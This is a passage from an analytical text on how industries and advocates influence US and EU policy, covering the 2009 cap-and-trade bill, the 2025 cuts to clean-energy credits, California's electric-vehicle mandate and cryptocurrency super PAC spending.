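Supporters of the bill had wealthy companies and experienced lobbyists too. The U.S. Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), launched in January 2007, brought together more than two dozen chief executives and the leaders of large environmental organisations, including the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF). Their precedent was the 1990 trading system for pollution that causes acid rain, which cut emissions at a lower cost than expected. USCAP's leaders knew that some Democrats from coal and oil states would vote no, and they counted on business to win Republican votes.

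To win over industry and its representatives, the bill's sponsors planned to give away about 60 percent of the permits over the life of the programme. The resulting scheme was hard to explain to voters. Opponents called it "cap and tax", and House Republicans claimed it would cost the average household more than $3,000 a year. They counted the money companies would pay for permits as a cost to households but ignored how the government would use it. They cited a study by an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who objected. The Congressional Budget Office estimated a net cost of about $175 per household in 2020, with a small gain for the poorest fifth.

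Ordinary people had reasonable worries about their bills, but some of the letters expressing those worries to Congress were written in the names of invented people. A firm working for a coal industry group sent members at least a dozen forged letters, some in the names of local Hispanic and Black organisations.

Skocpol (2013) argues in *Naming the Problem* that USCAP's strategy of bargaining among insiders was unlikely to succeed in a Congress where Republicans had moved sharply to the right. She compares it with the campaign for health insurance reform, which Congress passed in 2010. Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and community groups, spent $47 million building networks in dozens of states to press members of Congress at home. Climate funders put more money into new organisations, but much of it went to USCAP's negotiations and to advertising. When Tea Party protesters,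 conservatives opposed to taxes and regulation, filled local meetings in the summer of 2009, supporters of the climate bill had little organised strength to answer them. No Republican senator backed any version of the bill.

Eric Pooley, who wrote a book about the campaign and then joined EDF, replied in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed*. He agrees that environmentalists had no plan for the Tea Party, but he credits USCAP with getting the bill through the House. He says the alliance was only one part of the strategy, and that campaigners also sought support from unions, veterans and churches but failed in the execution. In his account, they saw a brief political opening and so did not have time to build a movement first.

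Joe Romm, a blogger at a Democratic think tank, put 60 percent of the blame on the bill's opponents, 30 percent on the media, 5 percent on centrists and most of the remaining 5 percent on President Obama. In Grist, Romm argued that the biggest mistake was not using reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. He recounted a meeting from Pooley's book that reflects badly on USCAP. The Senate's Democratic leader suggested reconciliation in March 2009, but the heads of EDF and the utility Duke Energy talked him out of it.

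Skocpol answered that more than two dozen Democratic senators voted in April 2009 to rule out reconciliation for climate legislation. That vote makes Romm's alternative look much less realistic and supports her view that Democrats needed pressure from their own voters. It does not show that organisers could have built enough of that pressure in coal states within two years. Health reform was also easier to win support for, because it offered people insurance, while cap and trade would have raised energy prices to prevent harm mostly in the future. In Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight*, David Roberts makes the fair point that if there had been no filibuster, or if the recession had come later, the bill would have passed and people would be praising USCAP's strategy.

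### From green jobs to subsidies

Some advocates had long preferred to promise benefits. The Sierra Club and the United Steelworkers union founded the BlueGreen Alliance in 2006 to argue that climate policy would create good jobs. Environmentalists used such language during the fight over cap and trade, and after the bill failed, Skocpol reports, consultants urged them to talk even more about "green jobs" and dependence on foreign oil, and to avoid mentioning global warming.

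Claims about green jobs need as much checking as claims about household costs. A count of workers at a new solar factory does not show how many would otherwise have had jobs elsewhere, or how many jobs other employers lost because of the taxes or energy prices that paid for the factory. The total also depends on what is classed as a green job. The federal government counted 3.1 million green jobs in 2010, including many bus drivers.

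The Green New Deal combined a promise of jobs with the kind of grassroots pressure that Skocpol had found missing. A photograph in MPR News' *What a botched climate bill can teach us about passing reform today* (2019) shows activists occupying Nancy Pelosi's office in December 2018, shortly before she became Speaker of the House. Two months later Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Edward Markey, who had co-written the 2009 bill, introduced a non-binding resolution. It called for a ten-year effort to cut emissions, along with guaranteed jobs and health care for all, and did not mention a carbon price.

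Opponents wrongly said the Green New Deal would ban hamburgers and air travel, though a fact sheet from Ocasio-Cortez's office had joked about getting rid of "farting cows and airplanes". Abel Gustafson and colleagues (2019) found that support among Republican voters fell from 64 to 44 percent in about four months as more of them heard of the plan. The Senate rejected the resolution 57 to 0. Most Democrats voted "present" to protest the Republicans' decision to force a vote.

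In 2022 Democrats used reconciliation to pass a major climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, without any Republican votes. The law relied mainly on tax credits for clean electricity, factories, vehicles and home improvements, and had few penalties. Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia, a coal state, had blocked an earlier plan that would have charged utilities for adding clean power too slowly. Lamb and colleagues list "no sticks, just carrots" among the arguments used to delay climate action. Yet forecasters expected the law to cut emissions substantially, so preferring incentives is not always a way of avoiding action.

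Subsidies also seemed politically safer than a carbon price. Taxpayers bore the cost through the federal budget, where few would notice it, while companies could announce new factories. Most of the announced factory investment went to districts represented by Republicans, and supporters hoped those who benefited would defend the law if Democrats lost power.

### Did the beneficiaries protect the law?

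By 2025 Republicans controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress, and they needed money to extend the tax cuts they had passed in 2017. In March, 21 House Republicans signed a letter urging their party to keep energy tax credits. Almost all of the signers later voted for the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which cut many of those credits. Republicans passed it by reconciliation, as Akin's *Significant Cuts to IRA Clean Energy Tax Credits* notes, and President Trump signed it on 4 July 2025.

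Summaries by Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm, and EY (2025), an accounting firm, give most of the new terms for the main beneficiaries:

| Beneficiary | What happened to the tax credit |
|---|---|
| Households installing solar panels | Ended after 2025 |
| Wind and solar farms | Only for projects begun by 4 July 2026 or running by the end of 2027 |
| Clean hydrogen producers | Only for projects begun before 2028 |
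| Factories making clean energy equipment | Mostly kept, but wind components lose it after 2027 |
| New nuclear and geothermal plants | Kept in full for projects begun by 2033 |

Even groups that followed the law closely describe its effects differently. BlueGreen Alliance's *OBBBA user guide* (2025) condemns the cuts but lists the manufacturing credit as one of many that survived largely unchanged. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, lists the same credit among those Congress killed or slashed. Factories kept most of their subsidy, but some lost it early, and new limits on ties to China and certain other countries made the credit harder to claim.

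Lobbying did change some terms. The House bill would have given wind and solar developers only 60 days to begin construction. The Senate gave them a year after Republican senators from Iowa and Alaska pressed for more time. It also dropped a proposed tax on wind and solar projects. The House would have ended the hydrogen credit in 2025, but the Senate kept it for two more years. The American Petroleum Institute had defended the hydrogen and carbon capture credits, since oil companies were investing in both technologies. The wind and solar trade associations lobbied for their own credits, while Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group founded with Koch money, campaigned for repeal. Lobbying filings do not list spending by credit, so nobody can compare the amount spent on each credit with what happened to it.

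The credit for clean electricity shows most clearly that having beneficiaries in Republican districts was not enough to save a subsidy. Wind, solar, nuclear and geothermal plants all qualified for it under the 2022 law, but Congress cut off only wind and solar early. Both industries had many projects in Republican states and had long received subsidies. Beveridge & Diamond's *The One Big Beautiful Bill Act Is Very Ugly* points out that the credit had replaced ones in place for decades. Congress may have singled out wind and solar because Trump had campaigned against wind power, because many Republicans saw nuclear and geothermal plants as more reliable, or because wind and solar claimed much more money, so cutting them saved more.

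Both sides said they were protecting ordinary people from higher costs. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally opposes special tax breaks, argued that the home energy credits mostly helped richer households and achieved small emission cuts at a high cost. *Setbacks and Silver Linings* (2025), from C2ES, a group that supports climate policy, reports projections that the law will cost households and businesses more than $50 billion over a decade and raise annual emissions by 7 percent by 2035. Both arguments could be right, since the first concerns the cost to taxpayers and the second the cost of energy.

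Having many beneficiaries did little to protect a tax credit. Americans claimed the home energy credits on about 3.4 million tax returns for 2023, but these households had no organisation of their own and lost the credits within six months. The much smaller hydrogen industry, which had the support of oil companies, got two more years.

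## Claims about feasibility: carmakers, oil companies and electric vehicles

Governments can use tax credits to reward companies for selling cleaner products, or they can require it with technology-forcing rules, which set standards that existing commercial products cannot yet meet. American regulators used such rules in the 1970s to get catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, into new cars. In 1990 California tried the same approach with electric cars, and carmakers, oil companies and regulators have argued about it ever since.

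These arguments are mostly about forecasts, because nobody can know whether a product will be ready in eight years or what it will cost. Carmakers have the best information, but a company that admits it can meet a tough standard is likely to get one. Regulators know this and discount what companies tell them, including sincere warnings. Supporters have reasons to be too optimistic, since an agency has to show that its rule is feasible and a start-up has to attract investors.

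Electric cars add a further uncertainty because a carmaker that must sell a certain share of them depends on customers wanting them, whereas a factory owner can install a filter regardless of demand.

### How California adopted its mandate

The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution agency, adopted its zero-emission vehicle mandate on 28 September 1990. From 1998, 2 percent of the cars and light trucks that each large carmaker sold in California would have to produce no exhaust emissions. The share would rise to 5 percent in 2001 and 10 percent in 2003. A carmaker could instead pay $5,000 for each car it fell short. At the time, only battery cars could realistically qualify.

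Collantes and Sperling (2008), in *The origin of California's zero emission vehicle mandate*, explain the mandate with John Kingdon's theory that a proposal advances when a recognised problem, an available solution and favourable politics coincide. The problem was smog, as the Los Angeles region exceeded the federal ozone standard on 176 days in 1988 and California risked losing federal money for roads. Carmakers had little political influence in the state because they had few factories there.

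In January 1990, General Motors (GM) unveiled the Impact, a two-seat electric prototype that GM's chairman, Roger Smith, said could travel 124 miles on a charge. Don Drachand, who ran CARB's vehicle emissions division, already believed that California would eventually have to require electric cars. He and his staff drove the Impact and were extremely impressed.

Smith had been more careful than many people later remembered. He said GM was about two-thirds of the way to a marketable car and acknowledged that the batteries would need frequent replacement. CARB's supporting document nevertheless stated that GM planned to introduce the car by 1996. Managers at Ford and Chrysler privately thought GM was overselling the Impact, but GM's publicity made it hard for them to argue that electric cars were impossible.

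Opposition to the electric car mandate was mild in 1990. The mandate was a small part of a large package, and carmakers were more worried about emission limits that would apply sooner. Oil companies concentrated on a proposal to make them sell alternative fuels such as methanol, and none of their five witnesses at the hearing directly discussed the mandate. CARB had also promised to review the mandate every two years, so companies expected later chances to weaken it.

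Collantes and Sperling rely heavily on about 50 confidential interviews, which other researchers cannot check, and Sperling joined CARB's board in 2007. But the hearing transcript independently shows how little attention the mandate received.

### Campaigns, revisions and lawsuits

The oil industry took the mandate more seriously as 1998 approached. Its Californian and national trade associations jointly opposed the mandate at the 1996 review. Oil companies also funded a group called Californians Against Utility Company Abuse, which fought plans to let electricity companies bill all their customers for building charging stations. The group's name did not indicate its oil funding, but its objection was reasonable, since most of those customers would not own an electric car.

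Electricity companies had a commercial interest too, because they would sell the power. One of them, Southern California Edison, had partly funded a 1989 study on how battery cars could reduce smog.

CARB revised the mandate repeatedly. Wesseling (2015), in *Strategies of Incumbent Car Manufacturers in Sustainability Transitions*, describes the main changes:

| Year | What CARB changed |
|---|---|
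| 1996 | Dropped the requirements before 2003, while carmakers agreed to supply 3,750 demonstration cars |
| 1998 | Let very clean petrol cars meet part of the requirement |
| 2001 | Gave credit for hybrids, and extra credit for early sales and longer range |
| 2003 | Delayed the requirements by two years and let companies comply with a small number of hydrogen fuel-cell cars |
| 2008 | Let plug-in hybrids meet part of the requirement |
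| 2012 | Raised the requirements for 2018 to 2025, the first time it had made the mandate stricter |

Carmakers pushed for the earlier changes partly by arguing that nobody wanted electric cars. GM reportedly concealed its waiting lists. GM and Toyota funded a study that concluded the average consumer would not accept an electric version of Toyota's RAV4 even if it were free. GM also commissioned research arguing that the mandate would make pollution worse, because higher prices for new cars would keep people driving old, dirty ones. People do keep cars longer when new ones cost more, but the size of the effect depends on how much prices rise, which was already in dispute.

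In 2001 and 2002 GM, DaimlerChrysler and several car dealers sued to block California's mandate. Including dealers allowed them to file in Fresno, in what one of Wesseling's interviewees called a "non-liberal court". They argued that by giving credit for hybrids' efficiency, California was regulating fuel economy, which federal law leaves to the national government. A federal judge blocked the mandate in June 2002, giving them a delay on legal grounds like the one opponents of nuclear power had won in *Calvert Cliffs*. CARB rewrote the mandate the following year, and the companies dropped their case.

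GM had meanwhile leased out the EV1, a production version of the Impact. In 2003 it recalled and destroyed almost all the cars still in use.

### Testing a forecast from 1990

CARB predicted in 1990 that commercially viable electric cars with good performance would be available by 1998. It estimated that they would cost about $1,350 more than similar petrol cars, and at most $3,500 more. These figures apparently excluded the cost of a home charger. CARB also assumed that savings on maintenance would roughly pay for replacement batteries.

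Other people involved in the debate expected those batteries to cost much more:

| Who | Estimate in 1990 | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| CARB's staff | Lower maintenance costs offset the replacements | About $0 |
| Roger Smith of GM | $1,500 every 20,000 miles, driving 10,000 miles a year | About $63 |
| Andrew Wortman, a CARB board member with an industry background | $3,000 to $4,000 every 15 months | $200 to $267 |

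CARB was wrong about 1998. It gave up its early targets in 1996, and GM built only about a thousand EV1s. In 2000 a panel of battery experts appointed by CARB estimated that, even in mass production, the battery alone would cost thousands of dollars more than the agency's original ceiling for the whole car. Chrysler had told the 1990 hearing that the necessary innovations would not arrive in time, and it was right about that date.

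CARB's staff could have made this mistake honestly. Collantes and Sperling found that the staff did little analysis because they added the mandate late and had little experience with electric cars. The staff had also seen carmakers meet earlier emission limits after calling them infeasible, so their optimism was understandable, although fitting a catalytic converter changes a car much less than replacing its engine. But the agency also had a reason not to look too hard for problems, because it needed an example of a feasible technology to defend its rule in court.

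Chrysler's correct forecast does not prove that the company was sincere, either, because a company that calls every new rule impossible will sometimes be right. As in the climate dispute, evidence of what a company believed privately is more useful. GM's managers expected the Impact to make up about 0.5 percent of the company's sales, a quarter of what the mandate would require in 1998, so their objection to the quota matched what they believed. If GM did hide its waiting lists, that would be evidence of bad faith.

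Carmakers can also make their own forecasts of low sales come true. If they build few electric cars and barely advertise them, low sales are weak evidence of how many people would have bought one.

Companies sometimes misjudge a technology when the mistake brings them no advantage. Geels, Smith Stegen and colleagues (2025), in *The temporal evolution of resistance strategies during low-carbon transitions*, report that Toyota's managers gave the Prius only a 5 percent chance of success, but it became the best-selling hybrid in the United States. In 1999 DaimlerChrysler projected that it would be selling fuel-cell cars by 2004 and quickly reach 100,000, but it never did. Toyota had nothing to gain from underrating its own car, so its managers' estimate looks like an honest mistake. DaimlerChrysler's forecast is harder to judge, because its engineers may have believed it, but promising fuel-cell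 cars was also a good way to argue against rules that favoured batteries.

Batteries eventually became much cheaper. BloombergNEF, a research firm, estimates that the average price of a lithium-ion battery pack fell from more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025. It was therefore a good forecast that batteries would not be cheap enough by 1998, but it would have been a bad one that they never would be. People on both sides often failed to distinguish between these two claims.

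### How carmakers' strategies changed

Wesseling collected 970 comments that individual carmakers made about the mandate between 2000 and 2013, mostly from CARB's records. He sorted them by whether the company was opposing the mandate, trying to shape it or supporting it. Some attempts to shape it would have helped every carmaker. He classed others as "competitive" because they favoured the company's own technology or hurt a rival's. The percentages below come from his counts:

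| Revision | Comments | Opposing | Shaping | Supporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 410 | about 75% | about 25% | 0% |
| 2003 | 167 | 52% | 44% | 4% |
| 2008 | 242 | 21% | 47% | 32% |
| 2012 | 151 | 5% | 54% | 42% |

The figures for 2001 are approximate because two of Wesseling's totals for that year differ, but both put opposition at about three-quarters.

The competitive comments help explain the change. In 2001 Toyota, which led in hybrids, wanted early credit for them, and GM objected. Ford and DaimlerChrysler, which had bought makers of neighbourhood electric vehicles (little more than golf carts that can be driven on roads), defended the generous credits these vehicles earned. Honda, which had not invested in them, opposed the credits. In 2012 BMW persuaded CARB to give extra credit to battery cars with a small backup engine, like the one it was about to sell. Ford called the credit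 overly generous.

Wesseling concludes that this rivalry helped break up the industry's united opposition. Once a company had invested in a technology, it could gain more from a rule that rewarded that technology than from no rule. Collantes (2005), in *The California Zero-Emission Vehicle Mandate*, reached a compatible result with a mathematical model of a regulator and competing carmakers, in which competition tends to stop the carmakers from colluding and the regulator can use that to get more from them.

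Opposition may have fallen for other reasons. Companies had less to oppose after CARB had weakened the mandate several times, although opposition kept falling in 2012, when CARB made it stricter. The government's rescue of GM and Chrysler after the 2008 financial crisis may also have made it awkward for them to attack environmental rules. Chrysler's record fits the rescue explanation better than the rivalry one. The share of its comments opposing the mandate outright fell from 49 percent in 2000–2006 to 17 percent in 2007–2013, although it had sold hardly any electric cars apart from neighbourhood vehicles.

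Opposing comments from companies and industry coalitions combined fell from more than 300 in 2001 to 60 in 2012, so a shift of opposition from carmakers to their trade associations cannot account for most of the decline. Carmakers may still have left some of the opposition to these associations. Wesseling found 170 comments from trade associations and other coalitions, none of them supportive, and 53 of their 69 comments on the 2012 revision opposed the mandate.

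The counts cover only what companies said on the record and leave out private meetings. For the 1990s, Wesseling had to rely mainly on other people's accounts. He says the campaigns in that decade also included attempts to mobilise the public.

### Resisting electric cars while building them

A company can invest in electric cars and still lobby against rules that require them. Geels and colleagues compare American, German and Japanese carmakers from the 1970s to 2025, using a model in which companies first ignore a problem, then make small improvements, explore alternatives, sell the new technology alongside the old, and finally switch to it. They find that carmakers in all three countries kept resisting after they began investing seriously in battery cars, but the carmakers' arguments shifted from whether to switch to how fast. Delay postpones spending on new factories and extends the profits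 from existing ones.

American companies were more willing to dispute climate science and sue regulators, while German and Japanese companies relied more on close relations with officials. Chancellor Angela Merkel helped German carmakers by personally lobbying to delay a vote on stricter European emission limits.

At first, Toyota and Honda resisted less, because they saw clean cars as a chance to beat foreign competitors. But their success with hybrids gave them a profitable product to protect. After Mitsubishi and Nissan launched mass-market battery cars in 2009 and 2010, Toyota and the Japanese carmakers' association campaigned against policies that favoured batteries over hybrids.

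The association warned that phasing out petrol cars could harm 5.5 million workers. Geels and colleagues put the number employed in the Japanese car industry itself at 867,000. The larger figure covers the wider automotive sector, where many people would have work no matter what powered the cars.

Toyota also argued that battery cars save little carbon when power stations burn fossil fuels to charge them. The Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council had raised a similar point in 1990, when they backed California's mandate but objected to the term "zero emission" because it ignored pollution from power stations. The saving depends on the local electricity supply and grows as that supply gets cleaner, so Toyota's argument was a better reason to clean up power stations than to keep building petrol engines.

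Geels and colleagues judged how important each kind of resistance was instead of counting statements or spending. Their comparison between countries is therefore less precise than Wesseling's figures for California, but it covers a much longer period and includes private lobbying that his method could not capture.

### "Ban", "choice" and competition with China

In 2022 CARB decided that by 2035 every new car sold in California must be a zero-emission vehicle or a plug-in hybrid. The requirement would begin at 35 percent for 2026 models. Opponents called this a ban on petrol cars, which was partly accurate. Carmakers would have to stop selling new cars that ran only on petrol, but people could keep the ones they had and buy used ones.

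"Ban" was a much less accurate description of the federal limits the EPA issued in 2024. These applied to the average emissions of a company's new cars, so companies could meet them with a mixture of electric, hybrid and petrol models. The oil refiners' trade association, American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers, nevertheless spent more than $1 million on swing-state advertisements accusing the EPA of banning petrol cars.

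The refiners put their own name on that campaign, but an earlier one was less open about its backers. Energy4US opposed electric car policies and ran Facebook advertisements asking people to support President Trump's "car freedom agenda". Geels and colleagues list it among "user or consumer groups", but the *New York Times* traced it to the oil industry in 2018.

Supporters of the rules talked about clean air, new jobs in battery factories and competition with China, where battery cars and plug-in hybrids made up nearly half of sales in 2024. Opponents also talked about jobs and China, warning that engine plants would close and that electric cars would make the country depend on Chinese batteries. Both sides had a point about China, because American carmakers needed experience with electric cars to compete abroad and Chinese companies dominated the supply of batteries. The United States and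 the European Union both raised tariffs on Chinese electric cars in 2024, which protected their carmakers at home but not in other markets.

The industry was divided again by then. In 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen had agreed with California on emission limits, while GM, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler backed the Trump administration's attempt to take away the state's power to set its own. New companies that made only electric cars generally wanted strict rules, partly for commercial reasons. Tesla earned about $2.8 billion in 2024 by selling regulatory credits to carmakers that would otherwise have missed their targets.

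GM's position changed more than once. In 2021 it announced that it hoped to stop selling petrol cars by 2035. In May 2025 it asked thousands of office staff to urge senators to overturn California's rule setting the same deadline, saying the rule threatened consumer choice. A company can drop a voluntary goal without strictly contradicting itself if customers do not respond, but GM had helped persuade people that the date was realistic, much as it had with the Impact.

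California can set its own vehicle standards only if the EPA grants a waiver of federal preemption, and other states may then copy them. Eleven other states had adopted California's 2035 rule. Carmakers argued that the first target was unattainable. Their case was stronger in most of those states than in California, where about a quarter of new cars sold in 2024 were already zero-emission vehicles or plug-in hybrids.

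Republicans in Congress revoked the waiver using the Congressional Review Act, which allows a simple majority to cancel a recent federal rule. Both the Government Accountability Office and the Senate parliamentarian had advised that a waiver was not a rule under that law. The House voted 246 to 164 for the resolution, with 35 Democrats in favour, and the Senate passed it 51 to 44. President Trump signed it on 12 June 2025. California and ten other states sued the same day.

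Carmakers were less successful in defending subsidies. Their American trade association had asked to keep the federal tax credit of up to $7,500 for electric cars, which the Inflation Reduction Act had extended. Congress ended it on 30 September 2025. That day Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said he would not be surprised if electric cars fell to 5 percent of the American market. Cox Automotive, a research and sales company, put their share at just under 6 percent in the last quarter of the year.

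Farley's forecast was close, but the quarter was unusual because many buyers had rushed to buy cars before the credit expired. Ford also had some control over the outcome. In December it announced $19.5 billion in charges, mostly from scaling back its electric car plans, and ended production of its electric F-150 pickup. In February 2026 the EPA withdrew its finding on greenhouse gases and abolished the federal limits on greenhouse gas emissions from cars.

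European carmakers made a similar case. The European Union had decided in 2023 that new cars must emit no carbon dioxide from 2035, after Germany held up the final vote to win a promise of an exemption for synthetic fuels. In August 2025 the heads of the European carmakers' and parts suppliers' associations wrote that the targets for 2030 and 2035 were no longer feasible. Battery cars made up about 17 percent of the EU's new car sales that year, far below 100 percent, but that share was little evidence of what companies could achieve in another ten years.

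On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed that carmakers cut new cars' emissions by 90 percent, instead of 100 percent, from 2021 levels by 2035. They would have to compensate for the remaining 10 percent through the use of low-carbon European steel or the supply of cleaner fuels. The change needed approval from the European Parliament and national governments.

Geels and colleagues mention an open letter in which 150 firms with electric car businesses asked the EU not to weaken the target. Volvo Cars also criticised the Commission's proposal. It had invested heavily in electric models on the assumption that its competitors would have to do the same. Relaxing the rule gave more time to companies that had moved slowly and reduced the advantage of those that had expected the deadline to hold.

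## Electoral threat: cryptocurrency money and Congress

Carmakers and oil companies argued mainly about what electric cars could do. Cryptocurrency companies have also made claims about their technology, but in 2023 they began building one of the largest political funds in the United States, and its advertisements rarely mention cryptocurrency.

The fund works largely as an electoral threat. It spends money to punish or reward a few legislators, with the aim of changing how all of them behave. A senator who watches an industry spend millions against a colleague may decide that criticising the industry is not worth the risk, even if no lobbyist has ever called him. The method doesn't require persuading voters about cryptocurrency, and it works best on subjects that few of them follow. It can also influence politicians on whom the industry has never spent money, whereas a donor seeking access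 pays for a hearing with a particular politician.

### From financial freedom to "regulation by enforcement"

Bitcoin started in January 2009 as a way to send payments online without a bank. Early supporters presented it as financial freedom, because no government could print more of it or easily freeze an account. Companies later also promoted cryptocurrency as a way to help people whom banks had turned away.

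El Salvador tested the second claim in 2021, when it made bitcoin legal tender and offered citizens $30 to download a payment app. Alvarez, Argente and Van Patten (2023), in *Are cryptocurrencies currencies?*, surveyed 1,800 households and found that most people who downloaded the app stopped using it after spending the bonus. Those who continued tended to be young, educated men who already had bank accounts. The claim about freedom has more support, since people in countries with high inflation have used dollar-backed tokens to protect their savings.

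In November 2022, customers of FTX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, rushed to withdraw their money, and about $8 billion of it was missing. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the industry's best-known advocate in Washington. He had openly given about $40 million in that year's elections, mostly to Democrats, and had supported a Senate bill to give more authority over cryptocurrency to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a small agency. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, and prosecutors said he had used customers' money for political donations. The bill died, and many politicians gave his donations away.

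Like Three Mile Island, the collapse gave both sides material for their arguments. Critics, who already cast ordinary savers as victims and exchanges as villains, added criminals and hostile governments to their story. Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, wanted a crackdown on the use of cryptocurrency to fund terrorism and evade sanctions, according to The Block's *Former Sen. Sherrod Brown defeats Jon Husted* (2026). In 2024, Americans reported to the FBI $9.3 billion in losses from scams involving cryptocurrency, although in some of these cryptocurrency was only the means of payment. Chainalysis, a company that sells tracing software, estimates that known criminal use makes up less than 1 percent of transactions by value.

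The industry blamed the lack of clear rules. After FTX failed, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stocks and other investments, sued several other companies, including the exchanges Coinbase and Binance. Its chairman, Gary Gensler, argued that most cryptocurrencies were securities under a 1946 Supreme Court test, which covers money that people put into a common enterprise hoping to profit from someone else's work. Companies that sell securities must register them and disclose their finances.

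Executives called this "regulation by enforcement" because the SEC was suing companies without first writing rules suited to digital tokens. Gensler replied that the law was already clear and companies were choosing to ignore it. In 2024 a judge let most of the SEC's case against Coinbase go ahead, but in January 2025 an appeals court ruled that the SEC had not adequately explained why it refused Coinbase's request for new rules.

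The industry and its allies also warned that companies would leave. Tim Scott, the Republican who succeeded Brown as committee chairman, said entrepreneurs wanted to build in the United States and "not be pushed offshore", according to ABA Banking Journal's *Stablecoin legislation hits roadblock in Senate* (2025). FTX was a convenient example because it ran its main exchange from the Bahamas, but clearer American rules would not necessarily have stopped its founder from taking customers' money.

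### How Fairshake works

Fairshake is the industry's main super PAC. *Ripple und die Krypto-Lobby nehmen Einfluss auf die US-Vorwahlen*, from the German trade site BTC-ECHO, lists Coinbase and the payments company Ripple as its largest donors for the 2026 elections, with $56 million and $48 million. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave another $24 million. Fairshake spends some of the money itself and some through two affiliates, Defend American Jobs, which supports Republicans, and Protect Progress, which supports Democrats. Fairshake reports its donors, so it is not a front group, but a viewer who saw either affiliate's name in an advertisement would have no reason to think of cryptocurrency.

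The advertisements are about whatever is likely to matter to voters in each race. *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, a Bloomberg report published in the Los Angeles Times, describes how donors to an AI super PAC later copied this approach.

Fairshake became known in early 2024 for spending $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman running for the Senate in California. Its advertisements accused her of taking money from drug, oil and banking interests. Porter was an ally of Senator Elizabeth Warren, the industry's most prominent critic, but had said little about cryptocurrency herself. If Fairshake wanted to deter other politicians, a mild critic was a good target, because attacking her suggested that even mild criticism could lead to heavy spending against them.

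Porter came third with about 15 percent of the vote. The two candidates who advanced to the general election each had about 32 percent, so she would probably have lost even without Fairshake's advertisements. The threat could still have worked, because it depended on what other politicians believed about why she lost.

Later that year Fairshake spent $40 million to help Bernie Moreno, a Republican and former car dealer, defeat Brown in Ohio. The Block gives only $12 million, apparently the amount Fairshake announced before it bought more advertising. Brown lost by just under 4 points, a much smaller margin than the 11 points by which Donald Trump carried the state. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of Coinbase, nevertheless concluded that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". Molly White, a software engineer, writer and long-standing critic of the industry who tracks its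 political spending, quotes the remark in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

Fairshake also helped defeat two House Democrats, Jamaal Bowman and Cori Bush, in their primaries. Pro-Israel groups spent far more against both, so it is hard to say how much Fairshake's spending mattered.

### What the industry got from Washington

The industry's largest early gains came from the SEC, and Fairshake's money does not explain them well. Gensler left when Trump took office in January 2025, and within months the agency dropped its cases against Coinbase and Binance. Its new chairman, Paul Atkins, had advised cryptocurrency companies. Trump had promised in July 2024 to fire Gensler, and Fairshake stayed out of the presidential race. Some of its donors and other industry figures gave money to Trump separately, so cryptocurrency money may have influenced his promises, but not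 by threatening members of Congress.

Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins, in July 2025. Stablecoins are tokens that an issuer promises to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The act requires issuers to hold a dollar in cash or similarly safe assets for each dollar of tokens and to publish their reserves every month. The Senate had blocked the bill in May, when Democrats demanded changes, including language to stop officials from profiting from stablecoins. Companies had been issuing stablecoins for years without the law, so Bill Hagerty, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, was wrong to call a vote against starting debate "a vote to eliminate the crypto industry in America".

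Dayen (2025), in *Crypto Bill Fails for Now, but Democratic Deal Remains Intact*, predicted that Democrats would supply the votes needed to pass the bill after winning cosmetic changes. Eighteen of them did so in June, and the bill passed the Senate 68 to 30. The final law did not stop the president's family from profiting from its own stablecoin.

*Crypto's midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*, a Reuters report published by CNA, links the law to the dozens of friendly legislators whom the industry had helped elect in 2024. Their own votes cannot have mattered much in the Senate. If Brown had kept his seat and voted no, the bill would still have had 67 votes, seven more than it needed to overcome a filibuster. He would also have lost the committee chairmanship, because Republicans would have won the Senate without his seat. Any larger effect of the money must have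 come through legislators other than those Fairshake had just helped elect.

Most of the House Democrats' support for the industry seems to have existed before Trump won, which suggests that his victory was not the main reason for it. In May 2024, two months after Porter's defeat and six months before the presidential election, 71 House Democrats voted for a bill to divide oversight of cryptocurrency between the SEC and the CFTC. In July 2025, 78 voted for its successor, the Clarity Act, which passed the House by 294 votes to 134. These votes don't show whether the Democrats feared Fairshake, had listened to lobbyists or simply thought that the industry needed rules.

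The Clarity Act would have given the CFTC the larger share of oversight, and critics said the industry was choosing the weaker regulator. Coinbase argued that tens of millions of people were investing in products without clear regulation, so even people who hated cryptocurrency should want a law. Community banks objected to letting stablecoin companies pay customers something like interest. They warned that depositors would move their money, leaving local banks with less to lend to farmers and small businesses. The banks were also protecting themselves from a competitor, which is compatible with their concern about lending.

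Trump's election had given the industry a friendly SEC, but the bill it wanted most failed in the Senate on 15 September 2026. Forty-nine senators voted to advance it, 11 short of the 60 needed, and 50 voted against. WYSO's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026), an NPR report, gives the president's business interests as a central reason. Trump had disclosed that he and his family made $1.4 billion from cryptocurrency in 2025. Republicans added restrictions on officials' holdings shortly before the vote, but Democrats objected that the Justice Department, led by Trump's former lawyer, would enforce them.

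The vote also showed a limit to Fairshake's threat. No Democrat voted to advance the bill, even though the super PAC still had about $129 million in August and the election was seven weeks away. Even Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego did not vote to advance it, though Fairshake had helped each of them with about $10 million in 2024.

### The 2026 elections

Fairshake soon committed $30 million to opposing Brown, who was running for Ohio's other Senate seat, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Democratic sweep of Congress forces crypto lobby to rethink* (2026). Other cryptocurrency groups joined the campaign, which became the most expensive the industry had run.

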